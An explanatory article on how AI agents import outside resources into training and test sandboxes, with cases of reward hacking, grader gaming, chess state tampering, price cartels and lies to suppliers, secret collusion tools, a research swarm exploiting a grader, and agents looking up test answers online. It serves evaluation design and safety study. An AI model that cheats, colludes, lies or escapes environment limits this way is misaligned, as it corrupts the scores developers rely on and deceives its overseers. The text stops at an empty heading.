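# How AI agents bring outside resources into closed training and test environments

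## What a closed environment is and what counts as an outside resource

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to take actions, such as reading files, running commands or visiting web pages, and chooses each next step based on the results. Developers train and test agents in environments, each made up of a task, the tools and data that come with it, and a rule that scores the result. Designers usually intend an environment to be closed, meaning that the agent works only with what they supplied. But agents have brought in outside resources, such as answers from the web, files left behind by earlier attempts, and passwords that opened other computers. This matters because developers use the scores to decide which behaviour training should strengthen and to judge what a model can do.

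Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, call such environments central to how the leading companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending over $1 billion on these environments within a year.

### A small coding task

Suppose an open-source library has a function that counts the days between two dates, but it fails whenever the interval includes 29 February. A designer takes a copy of the library from before anyone fixed the bug. The agent gets this copy, a written bug report, an editor and a command line, and must fix the function. At the end, a program runs twelve tests that the agent has not seen and gives a score of 1 if all twelve pass and 0 otherwise.

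A run is one attempt by one agent at the task (other writers say trial, episode or rollout). It takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent can break things without harming anything else. Software called the harness passes the model's commands to the sandbox, returns the results to the model, and keeps a transcript of the exchange.

Developers train most agents by reinforcement learning, in which the score serves as a reward. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an account of the Chinese company DeepSeek's sandbox platform, describes a loop of three stages: the model works on the task in its sandbox, the system scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters based on the score. A test has only the first two stages. A single job at DeepSeek may request 32,000 sandboxes, and one unit of the platform serves about three million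 a day, so people read at most a small fraction of what happens in them.

### The closure assumption

Anyone who relies on such a score assumes that a run's score depends only on the model and the resources supplied to that run, and that runs do not affect one another.

Training needs the first part because it rewards whatever produced the score. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, a description of a training system for coding agents, set this out formally. A verifier, the program that checks the work, takes the final state of the sandbox as its input and returns 0 or 1. The route to that state does not enter into it. The system makes several runs of the same task and gives each one an "advantage", which measures how far the run did better or worse than its group:

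advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + δ)

Here δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Roughly, a positive advantage makes what the model wrote during the run more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Let eight agents try the date task, and let two pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Now suppose that one of the two worked out the leap-year rule, while the other downloaded the library's current version and copied the corrected function. Both get 1.7. The update strengthens the download as much as the reasoning. If the task is so hard that only the copier passes, its advantage rises to about 2.6. The formula therefore gives a successful import the most weight on exactly those tasks that agents cannot otherwise solve. (If all eight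 copy, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.)

OpenAI describes a real case of this kind from its own training in its technical report on the July 2026 incident, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the training case, OpenAI had asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent exploited a weakness in the test setup, reached the original and copied it into its submission. It earned reward, and training reinforced the behaviour. Du and colleagues had already made the general point that the learning signal is "only as trustworthy as the sandbox and the verifier".

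The second part is also necessary for measurement. A test result is usually an average over many runs, and the usual error bars are calculated as if those runs were independent. If an agent's true success rate on the date task is one half, 100 independent runs estimate it with a standard error of 5 percentage points. A correlation of 0.1 between runs multiplies the variance by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, which raises the standard error to about 16.5 points. Correlation also affects measures of reliability. Anthropic's guide to building tests, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed). That calculation is valid only if the runs are independent. If the three runs always succeeded or failed together, the figure would be 75%.

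Dependence between runs can also raise the average score. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a project's record of changes, left by previous runs. Extra runs don't correct this error, because they only estimate the inflated average more precisely. Anthropic advises starting every run from a clean environment, and OpenAI intended something similar. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in most of its training and testing are "meant to remain isolated from one another".

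### History: learners that change their own inputs

Research on such effects predates language-model agents. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning programs that can raise their scores by changing the inputs they will meet later. For example, a news recommender can raise its score by predicting clicks better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They called the second effect auto-induced distributional shift, and they called an incentive to produce it "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist. In one of their experiments, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round, so a learner trained only on the present round should defect, and under ordinary training it did. The researchers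 then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the weakest of many parallel learners with copies of the strongest. The learners often began to cooperate with their future selves, although the reward had not changed. Each learner was a single adjustable number and could not plan, so selection alone was enough to produce cooperation. To prevent this, the researchers tried "context swapping", which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that none stays to benefit from its own earlier cooperation. This worked well in the simple games, though with some small populations cooperation persisted up to 20% of the time, and it did not work well in a simulated news service. Their argument for context swapping also explicitly assumes that the copies of the environment do not influence each other. This is the second part of the closure assumption, and a channel between sandboxes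 would violate it.

### Permeability, and how far the economic comparison goes

Economists call an economy closed if it does not trade with the rest of the world. By analogy, a closed economy of agents is an environment where the designer supplies and counts every resource an agent can use. An outside resource is anything useful to the task that the designer did not supply. An agent imports an outside resource by bringing it into a run.

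*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes "sandbox economies", linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It uses "permeability" for the extent to which developments inside and outside such an economy can influence each other. The paper argues that a sandbox economy may never be fully sealed if it is to have any value, since its agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses at some point.

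The comparison has limits. Tomašev and colleagues worry mostly about outward effects, such as a crash among trading agents that spreads to the human economy, whereas a test score is worthless once an answer has come in, even if nothing has gone out. Exchange between agents is the whole purpose of a market, but it is a fault between runs that should be independent. Tomašev and colleagues also treat a market's permeability as a collective property that no single actor controls, while an environment's designer can set its network rules task by task.

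So their claim about usefulness does not carry over unchanged, because how permeable an environment needs to be depends on the skill it is meant to train or test. The date task would still test whether an agent can repair a function if it were completely sealed, with every necessary package already in the sandbox. But a task that requires finding something on the live web could not be sealed this way.

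### Kinds of resource and kinds of channel

The date task gives a plain instance of each main kind of outside resource.

| Outside resource | What it would be in the date task |
|---|---|
| Information | The corrected function, as the library's maintainers later published it |
| Another run's work | A repaired file, or notes on the fault, from an earlier attempt |
| Computing power | A second machine on which the agent tries thousands of candidate repairs |
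| Credentials | A password or access token for the server that holds the hidden tests |
| Human help | A reply from a maintainer to whom the agent has written |

Computing power also counts as an outside resource. It contains no answers, but there is good evidence that having more of it can help agents solve tasks. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks for agents, under six processor and memory allowances, with the same model and harness. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest allowance. Up to about three times the specified allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Beyond that, agents began to solve problems they had failed before, for example by installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. On SWE-bench, a set of real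 software faults, a fivefold increase in memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 points, so the size of the effect depends on the task. Anthropic concludes that two agents with different budgets "aren't taking the same test". That applies equally to an agent that finds the extra budget for itself. OpenAI reports that in the July 2026 incident, agents pooled work and computing power across separate evaluations.

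Credentials are useful because they give access to other resources. Human help, unlike the other resources, involves someone who never agreed to take part in a test. During the same incident, an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another agent objected.

An import also needs a path into the environment. A side channel is a path that can let in an outside resource but that the designer did not intend for that use. A side channel that carries information from one run to another is called a cross-run channel.

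The network is the most obvious side channel. Agents on DeepSeek's platform looked for reachable servers that held copies of public code, and they installed newer releases of packages to find a finished version of what they had to write. Shared storage is less obvious because each sandbox may look isolated when examined alone. If many runs can write to the same service, such as a company's package store or a public wiki, it can pass answers from one run to another.

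Agents can use leftover files without a network connection. Huang and colleagues report that agents searched the platform's own logs for residual answers. DeepSeek also uses agents to build its environments, and the files they leave behind may contain the reference answer. The company therefore keeps builders and later agents on separate accounts and removes the builders' residual data before it packages an environment.

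Some tools have wider powers than the designer intended. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a mock social network and make it show a particular update time. The interface had no function for setting the time, so this was an impossible task, meaning one that an agent cannot solve by the intended route with the resources supplied. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser ran with full administrative rights over the machine, and used those rights to change the time, for which it received a positive reward.

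### Why designers leave openings

Most of these openings had a sensible purpose. Software depends on other software, so an agent that cannot install packages often cannot run the code it is supposed to repair. For this reason, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access. It later found that an agent had used the connection to read newer versions of the code that already contained the fix.

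OpenAI took a middle course. Its sandboxes fetched packages from an internal store instead of public registries. Where a task needed web pages, such as documentation, the designers could add a controlled cache. The rules varied with the workload, and OpenAI says they balanced security against utility based on its understanding of the threat at the time.

Another reason to allow internet access is realism. The UK's AI Security Institute left it on during a July 2026 security test because, the institute explains, a capable human attacker would have it too.

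Closing an environment also costs money. In DeepSeek's production system, one machine can host up to 3,200 containers, which are light sandboxes that share the core of one operating system, but only 800 small virtual machines, which isolate their contents better. Tasks also differ in the packages and services they need, so somebody has to prepare and check a separate closed image for many of them. Du and colleagues close their environments by packing the test dependencies into the image, hiding the project's history while the agent works, and leaving the network restrictions to a component that the agent cannot alter.

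A simpler compromise is the allow-list, a list of the only network destinations that a sandbox may contact. DeepSeek sets one for each task. But a permitted destination may hold more than the designer had in mind. In the date task, the server that supplies a harmless testing package may also supply next year's release of the date library.

### Solution contamination and grader gaming

Importing an outside resource is only one way for an agent to score well without doing the intended work. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a report on CAISI's own tests, Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where a model reaches information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to score highly without fulfilling the spirit of the task. Reward hacking, a broader term from training, covers both.

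CAISI found a simple case of contamination in Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles in which the answer is a secret string. Someone had accidentally left one of these strings in a configuration file, and agents found it without needing an internet connection. The example of grader gaming comes from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program in which an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition does not hold, failed when it should not have. The proposed fix was to remove duplicate entries from the data, but the model disabled the assertion instead, and the tests passed.

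The two faults need different repairs. Cutting off network access would not have stopped o4-mini, which used nothing from outside. A copied solution passes the date task's twelve tests, and adding more tests would not catch it, because a copied solution is normally correct. This partly undercuts Anthropic's advice to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". The advice is sensible because agents often find valid methods that the designer did not foresee, but a grader that ignores the path relies on the environment being closed to rule out invalid ones. Huang and colleagues conclude from DeepSeek's experience that checks on the final output cannot reliably establish whether an agent solved a task as intended.

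Successful cheating was mostly rare in CAISI's logs. Contamination accounted for at least 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs, while grader gaming reached 4.8% on an internal set of tasks about exploiting known software flaws. These figures are lower bounds from older models, and attempts were much more common than successes. By July 2026, AISI had reported that every model it had tested for cheating had attempted it.

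Whether something counts as an outside resource depends on what the designer meant to measure. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI study states that a test's validity depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, not on what the model intended. This rule is reasonable, but it requires designers to know their intent in some detail. OpenAI admits that the boundary is hard to draw in training, where a hidden shortcut is sometimes exactly what a developer wants an agent to find. On the date task, an agent might download a calendar package to check the leap-year rule, as any programmer would. If it downloads the next release of the date library instead, it has taken the answer, though the server may be the same and the command almost identical.

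## Games and simulated markets: outside help against deals made inside

An agent in a game can lie to a rival or break a promise using only the moves and messages that the rules allow. Or it can deal honestly with every other player while using a stronger outside program to choose its moves. Games have explicit rules and a running score, so dishonesty and outside help are easier to tell apart than in most software tasks.

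### A business with $500

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, built a simulated vending machine. In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2025) put single agents in charge of it to see whether they could keep making sensible decisions over a very long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop from which it rarely recovered. Petersson also wanted to measure how well models acquire capital. Because gaining resources is the task itself in this environment, whether it stays closed depends on where those resources come from.

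The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. The simulation would close its business after more than ten days of unpaid fees. Some suppliers overcharge or go bankrupt, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. In a conference talk also titled *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) explains that software simulates both the email and the purchases.

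The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Stock left in the machine counts for nothing. In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location. They may email, trade with and help one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately. Leaving out small items, an agent's result is therefore:

final balance = 500 + sales + payments from rivals − purchases − payments to rivals − refunds − daily fees

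Every term is money that the simulation itself created and recorded.

### Cartels and broken truces

In the July 2026 round of the Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents wrote to one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same busy street in San Francisco. Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 also tried to become a wholesaler and used discounts to pressure its competitors.

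Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the runs, while Sol broke two and Kimi one, according to Andon Labs' count in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements, such as dividing the products among the sellers. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs, whereas Sol paid $655 and still won. Agents could email a management address about any of this, but they received only an automatic reply, and nobody stepped in.

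Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when running a machine alone, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard, and Sol averaged $9,619. Both trade outlets mistakenly report Opus 5's figure as its average in this competition. The difference matters because competition changes what an agent can earn, as the next round showed. For *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, Andon Labs ran three newer models six times each on their own and then put them together in four Arena games.

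| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

All three models earned less when they had rivals nearby. An Arena balance therefore measures a model's performance against particular opponents, and the balances within one game depend on each other. The four games yielded twelve balances but only four independent observations. This dependence is intended in the Arena, and an analyst can account for it by treating each game as the unit of analysis.

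Conduct also changed between the rounds. Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

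### Why a price agreement is not an import

A cartel increases an agent's balance by raising its sales revenue, because simulated customers pay more when nobody undercuts the price. A false quote reduces what the agent spends on purchases, and a broken truce moves sales from one machine to another. In each case the agent uses email, which every competitor has, and the money comes from customers, suppliers or rivals inside the simulation, where the designer can trace all of it.

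An agent that broke into the simulation's files and read the formula for customer demand could set the best price for every product from the first day. The accounts would not show where that knowledge came from. Even if its emails were truthful, the agent would still have brought in outside information, and its balance would no longer measure how well it could learn what customers want.

Collusion is part of what the environment measures, because Andon Labs wanted to see how agents behave under commercial pressure. Petersson says the design creates incentives for misconduct without instructing agents to misbehave, so any misconduct is the agent's own choice. A cartel earns money without running the business any better, so a high balance gained this way may be weak evidence of business skill. A designer who wanted to measure only pricing and stock control would have good reason to forbid agreements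 or remove the email. If the rules had kept the competitors apart and they had found another place to exchange messages, the same agreement would have passed through a side channel.

The closed setting makes such results harder to interpret. Petersson quotes the reasoning of Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, which considered skipping a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. An agent that knows it is trading with software may cheat more readily than it would with people, or it may behave better because it suspects that somebody is watching. The agent's balance would not show which of these had happened.

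### A player that had read the rulebook

Andon Labs met a less obvious problem with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that the model recognized Vending-Bench during its run and recalled the benchmark's paper, including that each product had a reference price, a basic level of sales and a price elasticity (how strongly sales fall as the price rises).

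The designer had not supplied this knowledge, which was clearly relevant to the task. The model fetched nothing during the run. It had evidently learned about the paper in training, so the knowledge was already part of the model. The closure assumption allows a score to depend on the model, so in that narrow sense the environment stayed closed. The test was still weaker, because part of the task is to discover how customers respond to prices.

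In this case the memory does not seem to have helped much. Fable 5.2 took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for an exam question, and it suspected that its trading partners were fake. Some of these guesses were right, since Andon Labs' public description of the benchmark mentions dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. The model placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts, bargained weakly and finished 12th. A single result can't separate the effect of its suspicion from that of its other weaknesses. It does show that a model can know about a test without profiting from that knowledge, and that sealing the sandbox would not prevent a model from having the knowledge or profiting from it.

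### Chess with a second engine

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI agents, ran an experiment in early 2025 in which agents did get help from outside the game they were playing. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told agents to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player. The agents entered their moves through a command line, which also let them look at the files on the machine and start other programs.

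OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 45 of 122 games (37%) and won seven of them that way. DeepSeek's R1 tried in a little over a tenth of its 74 games. The researchers had told both models to win but had not suggested cheating. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which do not reason at length before they act, tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. In a revised version of the paper, Bondarenko and colleagues also list OpenAI's later o3 among the models that often cheated by default.

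The agents used several methods, only some of which were imports. One was to change the stored position so that the opponent was losing. This resembles grader gaming, since it falsifies the record that decides the result and takes nothing from outside. Another was to start a second copy of Stockfish and use its moves, which was an import because the playing strength was not the agent's own. The program was already on the machine, but the designers had supplied it only as an opponent. Whether something is an outside resource therefore depends on what the designers supplied it for as well as where it is stored.

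The second engine was also fairly little help. An agent that copies Stockfish's moves against Stockfish has at best an even match, while changing the position can give it a won game. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that a boundary held. Most of o1-preview's 45 attempts failed to produce a win, but in every attempt the agent had stopped playing the game that the researchers meant to test.

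### Secret tools for two players out of four

Every competitor in the Arena has email, while nobody offered the agent in the chess experiment a second engine. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied a case in between. They looked at whether agents would accept an advantage that the organiser of a game offers to one player and keeps secret from the others.

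The experiments used two games with four players each. Liar's Bar is a bluffing game in which a player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and a wrong challenge raises the challenger's risk of elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples beside a river. Pollution builds up in the river and eventually stops the apples from growing, so somebody has to spend time cleaning it. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

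One player receives an offer of a secret tool and may refuse it without penalty. If it accepts, it names a partner, who gets a separate invitation. The tool works only if both agree. One tool is a private message channel. The other is a strategic hint, which in Liar's Bar is an instruction for the two partners to challenge the other players but not each other. The standard offer states that the tool is secret and unfair to the other players.

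Both tools change only what the two partners know. If a player normally observes *o*, a partner with the channel observes (*o*, *m*), where *m* is the other partner's latest message. The rules, the scoring and the other players' observations stay the same, so any change in the scores has to come from how the partners use the added information.

Zeng and Rudzicz made each offer 500 times to each of the four smallest models and 100 times to each of the others. The table shows the share of offers each model accepted and the share that led to a working alliance.

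| Model | Accepted channel | Accepted hint | Channel alliance formed | Hint alliance formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8×7B, Qwen2.5-7B, and four Llama 3 and 3.1 models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 23% | 5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

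For ten of the twelve models, a plain statement that the tool was unfair made little difference. Many acknowledged the unfairness in their explanations and accepted anyway. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had low alliance figures because they offered the hint to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 97% and 95% of cases, and Claude always declined.

The two refusals depended on wording. When the offer described the same secret tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel in 58% of cases and the hint in 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel in 100% and the hint in 49%. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral version after refusing the one that mentioned unfairness. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent that refuses an openly improper resource will also refuse it when it is described as harmless. This matters for software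 environments, where useful servers and files are seldom labeled as unfair.

Zeng and Rudzicz also offered fair tools for analysis and guidance that were openly available to all players. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these every time, so it distinguished between fair and unfair offers when the wording made clear which was which. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the fair tools too, which makes its refusal of the unfair ones less informative. Pressure to win explains some of the behaviour of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but not that of most other models. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, the eight models with downloadable weights behaved as before, but GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. Both still took the private channel much more often than the hint, GPT-4.1 every time and DeepSeek-R1 in 68% of cases.

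Zeng and Rudzicz tested how the tools affected play with only the four smallest models and three random seeds per condition. When the tools worked as offered, the partners coordinated against the other players and opened lasting gaps in the scores. These results are weak evidence of how well a stronger model would use a secret channel. The acceptance rates are better evidence, but they too come from offers that an organiser made to the agent. An agent that looks for such a channel itself has to do considerably more than accept an offer.

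### A grader fault that spread through a shared library

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, a Google DeepMind paper that Clark summarises in *Import AI 472*, describes cheating among 100 agents that involved neither outside resources nor a private deal. The agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematics problems that ranged from simple exercises to open conjectures, and an automatic grader checked their proofs. They had a public message board, direct messages and a library that published every accepted proof to the whole group. Their instructions forbade any attempt to bypass the checking and said such work would be rejected.

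The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the group had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a fault in the grader that let it redefine notation to make a trivial proof pass. The library published that agent's accepted files like any others, so the method spread even before agents began to describe it in messages. Within 27 minutes the group had claimed the remaining 34 problems. The apparent solution rate rose from 0.65 to 1.26 problems a minute, on a set that included unsolved conjectures. A designer who looked only at the total would have recorded 71 out of 71, when the real result was 37, or 52%.

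Only 14% of the agents used the fault. DeepMind classed 9% as exploiters, who used it without hesitation, and 5% as converts, who held back at first and then joined in. Another 24% were whistleblowers, who refused to cheat and raised the alarm, and 62% never noticed the fault. The cheating still spoiled the result for every agent, because a claimed problem disappeared from the common pool and nobody could then solve it properly.

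The agents that converted to cheating had seen false proofs pass the grader and enter the library, and some concluded that the threat of rejection was a bluff. Others had lost problems they were honestly working on to agents that spent a fraction of the effort. The whistleblowers warned their peers, posted publicly, filed bug reports and suggested repairs, and one stopped proving in protest. None of this stopped the cheating, because nobody was reading the reports during the run and the agents could not dispute a claim or remove a false proof. The Arena's management address, which sent an automatic reply, had the same weakness.

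The agents gamed the grader without using anything from outside. The library was a permitted channel, open to everyone and recorded, but it made the damage much worse because it made one agent's discovery available to all of them within minutes. It was a reasonable feature for a collaborative project, but the project needed a better grader. If the 100 agents had been separate runs of a test, the same library would have been a cross-run channel and itself a fault.

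### A game that is open by design

SpaceMolt is an online space game whose players are AI agents. When its developers described it in a March 2026 post, *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand*, more than 3,400 agents had registered and around 700 were online at any time. The agents mine, trade, fight and form factions, and all prices come from trades between them. The developers wrote the post with Claude and warn that they could not verify every anecdote, though they took the main statistics directly from the game's data.

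People bring these agents in from outside, and many of the registered accounts belong to fleets, each run by one person. One fleet had over 100 automated miners and traders. Dozens of them destroyed themselves in waves because the game gave each returning ship free equipment. When the developers closed that loophole, the owner had accounts in the fleet kill one another to gain combat experience.

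None of this breaches a boundary, since the game admits anyone's agents and lets each person run any number of them. But it limits what the results can show. The richest 10% of players held 83% of the credits, which could reflect better strategy, an earlier start, a stronger model, or an owner who could afford more accounts. The developers record credits very precisely, but the game's records do not include the resources people bring in to earn them.

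The developers of SpaceMolt wrote a story about a mysterious signal, and a player founded a cult around much the same idea at about the same time or earlier. The developers attribute this to both having used Claude, with two separate copies of the model coming up with similar ideas. If they are right, two runs can produce strikingly similar work although nothing passed between them. Similarity alone does not prove that one run copied from another through a hidden channel.

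### A test for designers

For each resource that affected a result, a designer can check whether they supplied it to every player for that use, and whether they recorded or limited its use so that anyone reading the score can take it into account. Email in the Arena meets both conditions, but a second chess engine meets neither, even though the program was already on the machine.

One condition can also hold without the other. Zeng and Rudzicz supplied the secret hints and recorded every use of them, but gave them to only two of the four players. The economy stayed closed, but the players' scores could no longer be compared fairly. A score can be worthless even when both conditions hold. In DeepMind's swarm, every agent could read the library, but the grader was faulty.

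Internet search is harder to judge because the designer supplies the tool without knowing everything it may return. Every agent in Vending-Bench may search for wholesalers, but an agent that had never read the paper Fable 5.2 remembered could also look it up during a run. It would be using a tool that every competitor has to learn how the simulated customers decide what to buy, information that Andon Labs never supplied as part of the game.

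## Search agents that find a test's answers online

A search agent answers a question by querying the web, opening some of the results and writing a reply based on them. Most of what it retrieves is legitimate, but the test may also be online, with the correct answers next to the questions. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from the data company Scale AI, calls this problem search-time contamination. It occurs when a retrieved page gives clues to the answer because the page derives from the test, as a copy of the test would. Finding the relevant fact in an encyclopedia article does not count as contamination.

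Researchers had long worried about test questions leaking into training data, where a model can memorise them. Search-time contamination can happen even if the model has never seen the questions, because an agent can look them up during the test. It can therefore affect tests that appear after the model's training has ended.

Looking up answers online also leaves different evidence from a training-data leak. The web address appears in the transcript, whereas outsiders usually cannot inspect a model's training data and have to infer a leak from the model's behaviour. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), for example, identifies leaked test items from the way models continue a piece of text. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) also point out that search contamination is specific to a single run, because it depends on whether the run had web access and whether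 the model fetched the answer. A test's publisher therefore cannot certify in advance that scores will be uncontaminated.

### The Scale AI study

Han and colleagues used three tests. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which Scale AI helped to create, has 2,500 expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects. SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions, and the researchers asked each one four times. In May and June 2025, they gave the tests to three agents from the search company Perplexity. Perplexity's interface let them block websites, restrict a search to chosen sites and filter pages by date.

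Many test datasets are on Hugging Face. The owners of HLE and GPQA make users register before downloading the questions, but anyone who has registered can upload an open copy. A short program checked every address the agents had retrieved and marked a question as contaminated if an address contained both "huggingface" and the name of the test.

| Test | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
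|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

The study's headline figure of about 3% fits HLE best, and the rate over all nine combinations of test and agent is 2.1%. The check is crude. It can count a page that names the test without showing the answer, and it misses copies on other sites or under other names. Still, some transcripts leave little doubt that the agent used an answer it found online. In one, Sonar Deep Research had worked out its own answer to an HLE question, but then found a different one in an open copy of the test and submitted that instead.

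The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their tools could not read the site's dataset previews.

### A 15-point fall on 3% of the questions

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the rest, and Sonar Deep Research's was 20 points higher. Neither gained on GPQA. Such comparisons can mislead, because the questions for which an agent finds a copy may be easier or harder than the others. Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy on them fell by about 15%. The rerun also showed an effect for Sonar Deep Research on GPQA that the earlier comparison had not shown.

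Han and colleagues do not say whether the 15% drop is in percentage points or a proportion of the original accuracy. Percentage points are more likely, because they call the result an "accuracy difference" and elsewhere use percentages for the gap between two scores, such as o3's 2.2% lead over o4-mini. The version of *Search-Time Data Contamination* for a workshop at the NeurIPS conference reports the drop in its abstract but omits the figure.

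If the fall is in points, its effect on the whole test is:

change in overall score = share of questions affected × change on those questions = 0.03 × 15 = 0.45 points

That is about 11 of HLE's 2,500 questions. If the 15% were a relative drop, and the agent had answered 40% of the affected questions correctly, its accuracy on those questions would fall by 6 points and its overall score by only 0.18 points.

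Either figure is too small to affect a general claim about an agent's ability. For an agent that scores 25% on HLE, sampling error alone is about 0.9 points. But contamination always favours the agent that finds the copies. It can reorder two agents that are less than half a point apart, though it could not have closed o3's lead.

This calculation covers only Hugging Face, so Han and colleagues looked for other sources by running the full tests under different search rules. Searching roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on HLE, and blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of that gain. Limiting the search to pages from before each test's release also lowered the scores on HLE and SimpleQA, though they stayed well above the scores without search. Pages published after the release had therefore helped, and some of them probably repeated or discussed the questions. GPQA scores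 barely changed under any of the rules.

The date experiment is hard to interpret precisely because date filters are unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues took about 390 forecasting questions with known outcomes and used date filters to search only for pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page still contained strong evidence of what happened later. One article from 2016 revealed the answer because its list of related stories mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports similar faults in three search services that developers connect to agents. One service, Exa, gave no date for 61% of its results, and its filter let all of those through.

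Perplexity's filter also relied on page metadata, so some later copies of the tests may have passed it. If so, the fall in scores understates how much later pages contributed. But the filter also removed legitimate pages newer than the test, so not all of the fall reflects contamination.

### Measurements from 2026

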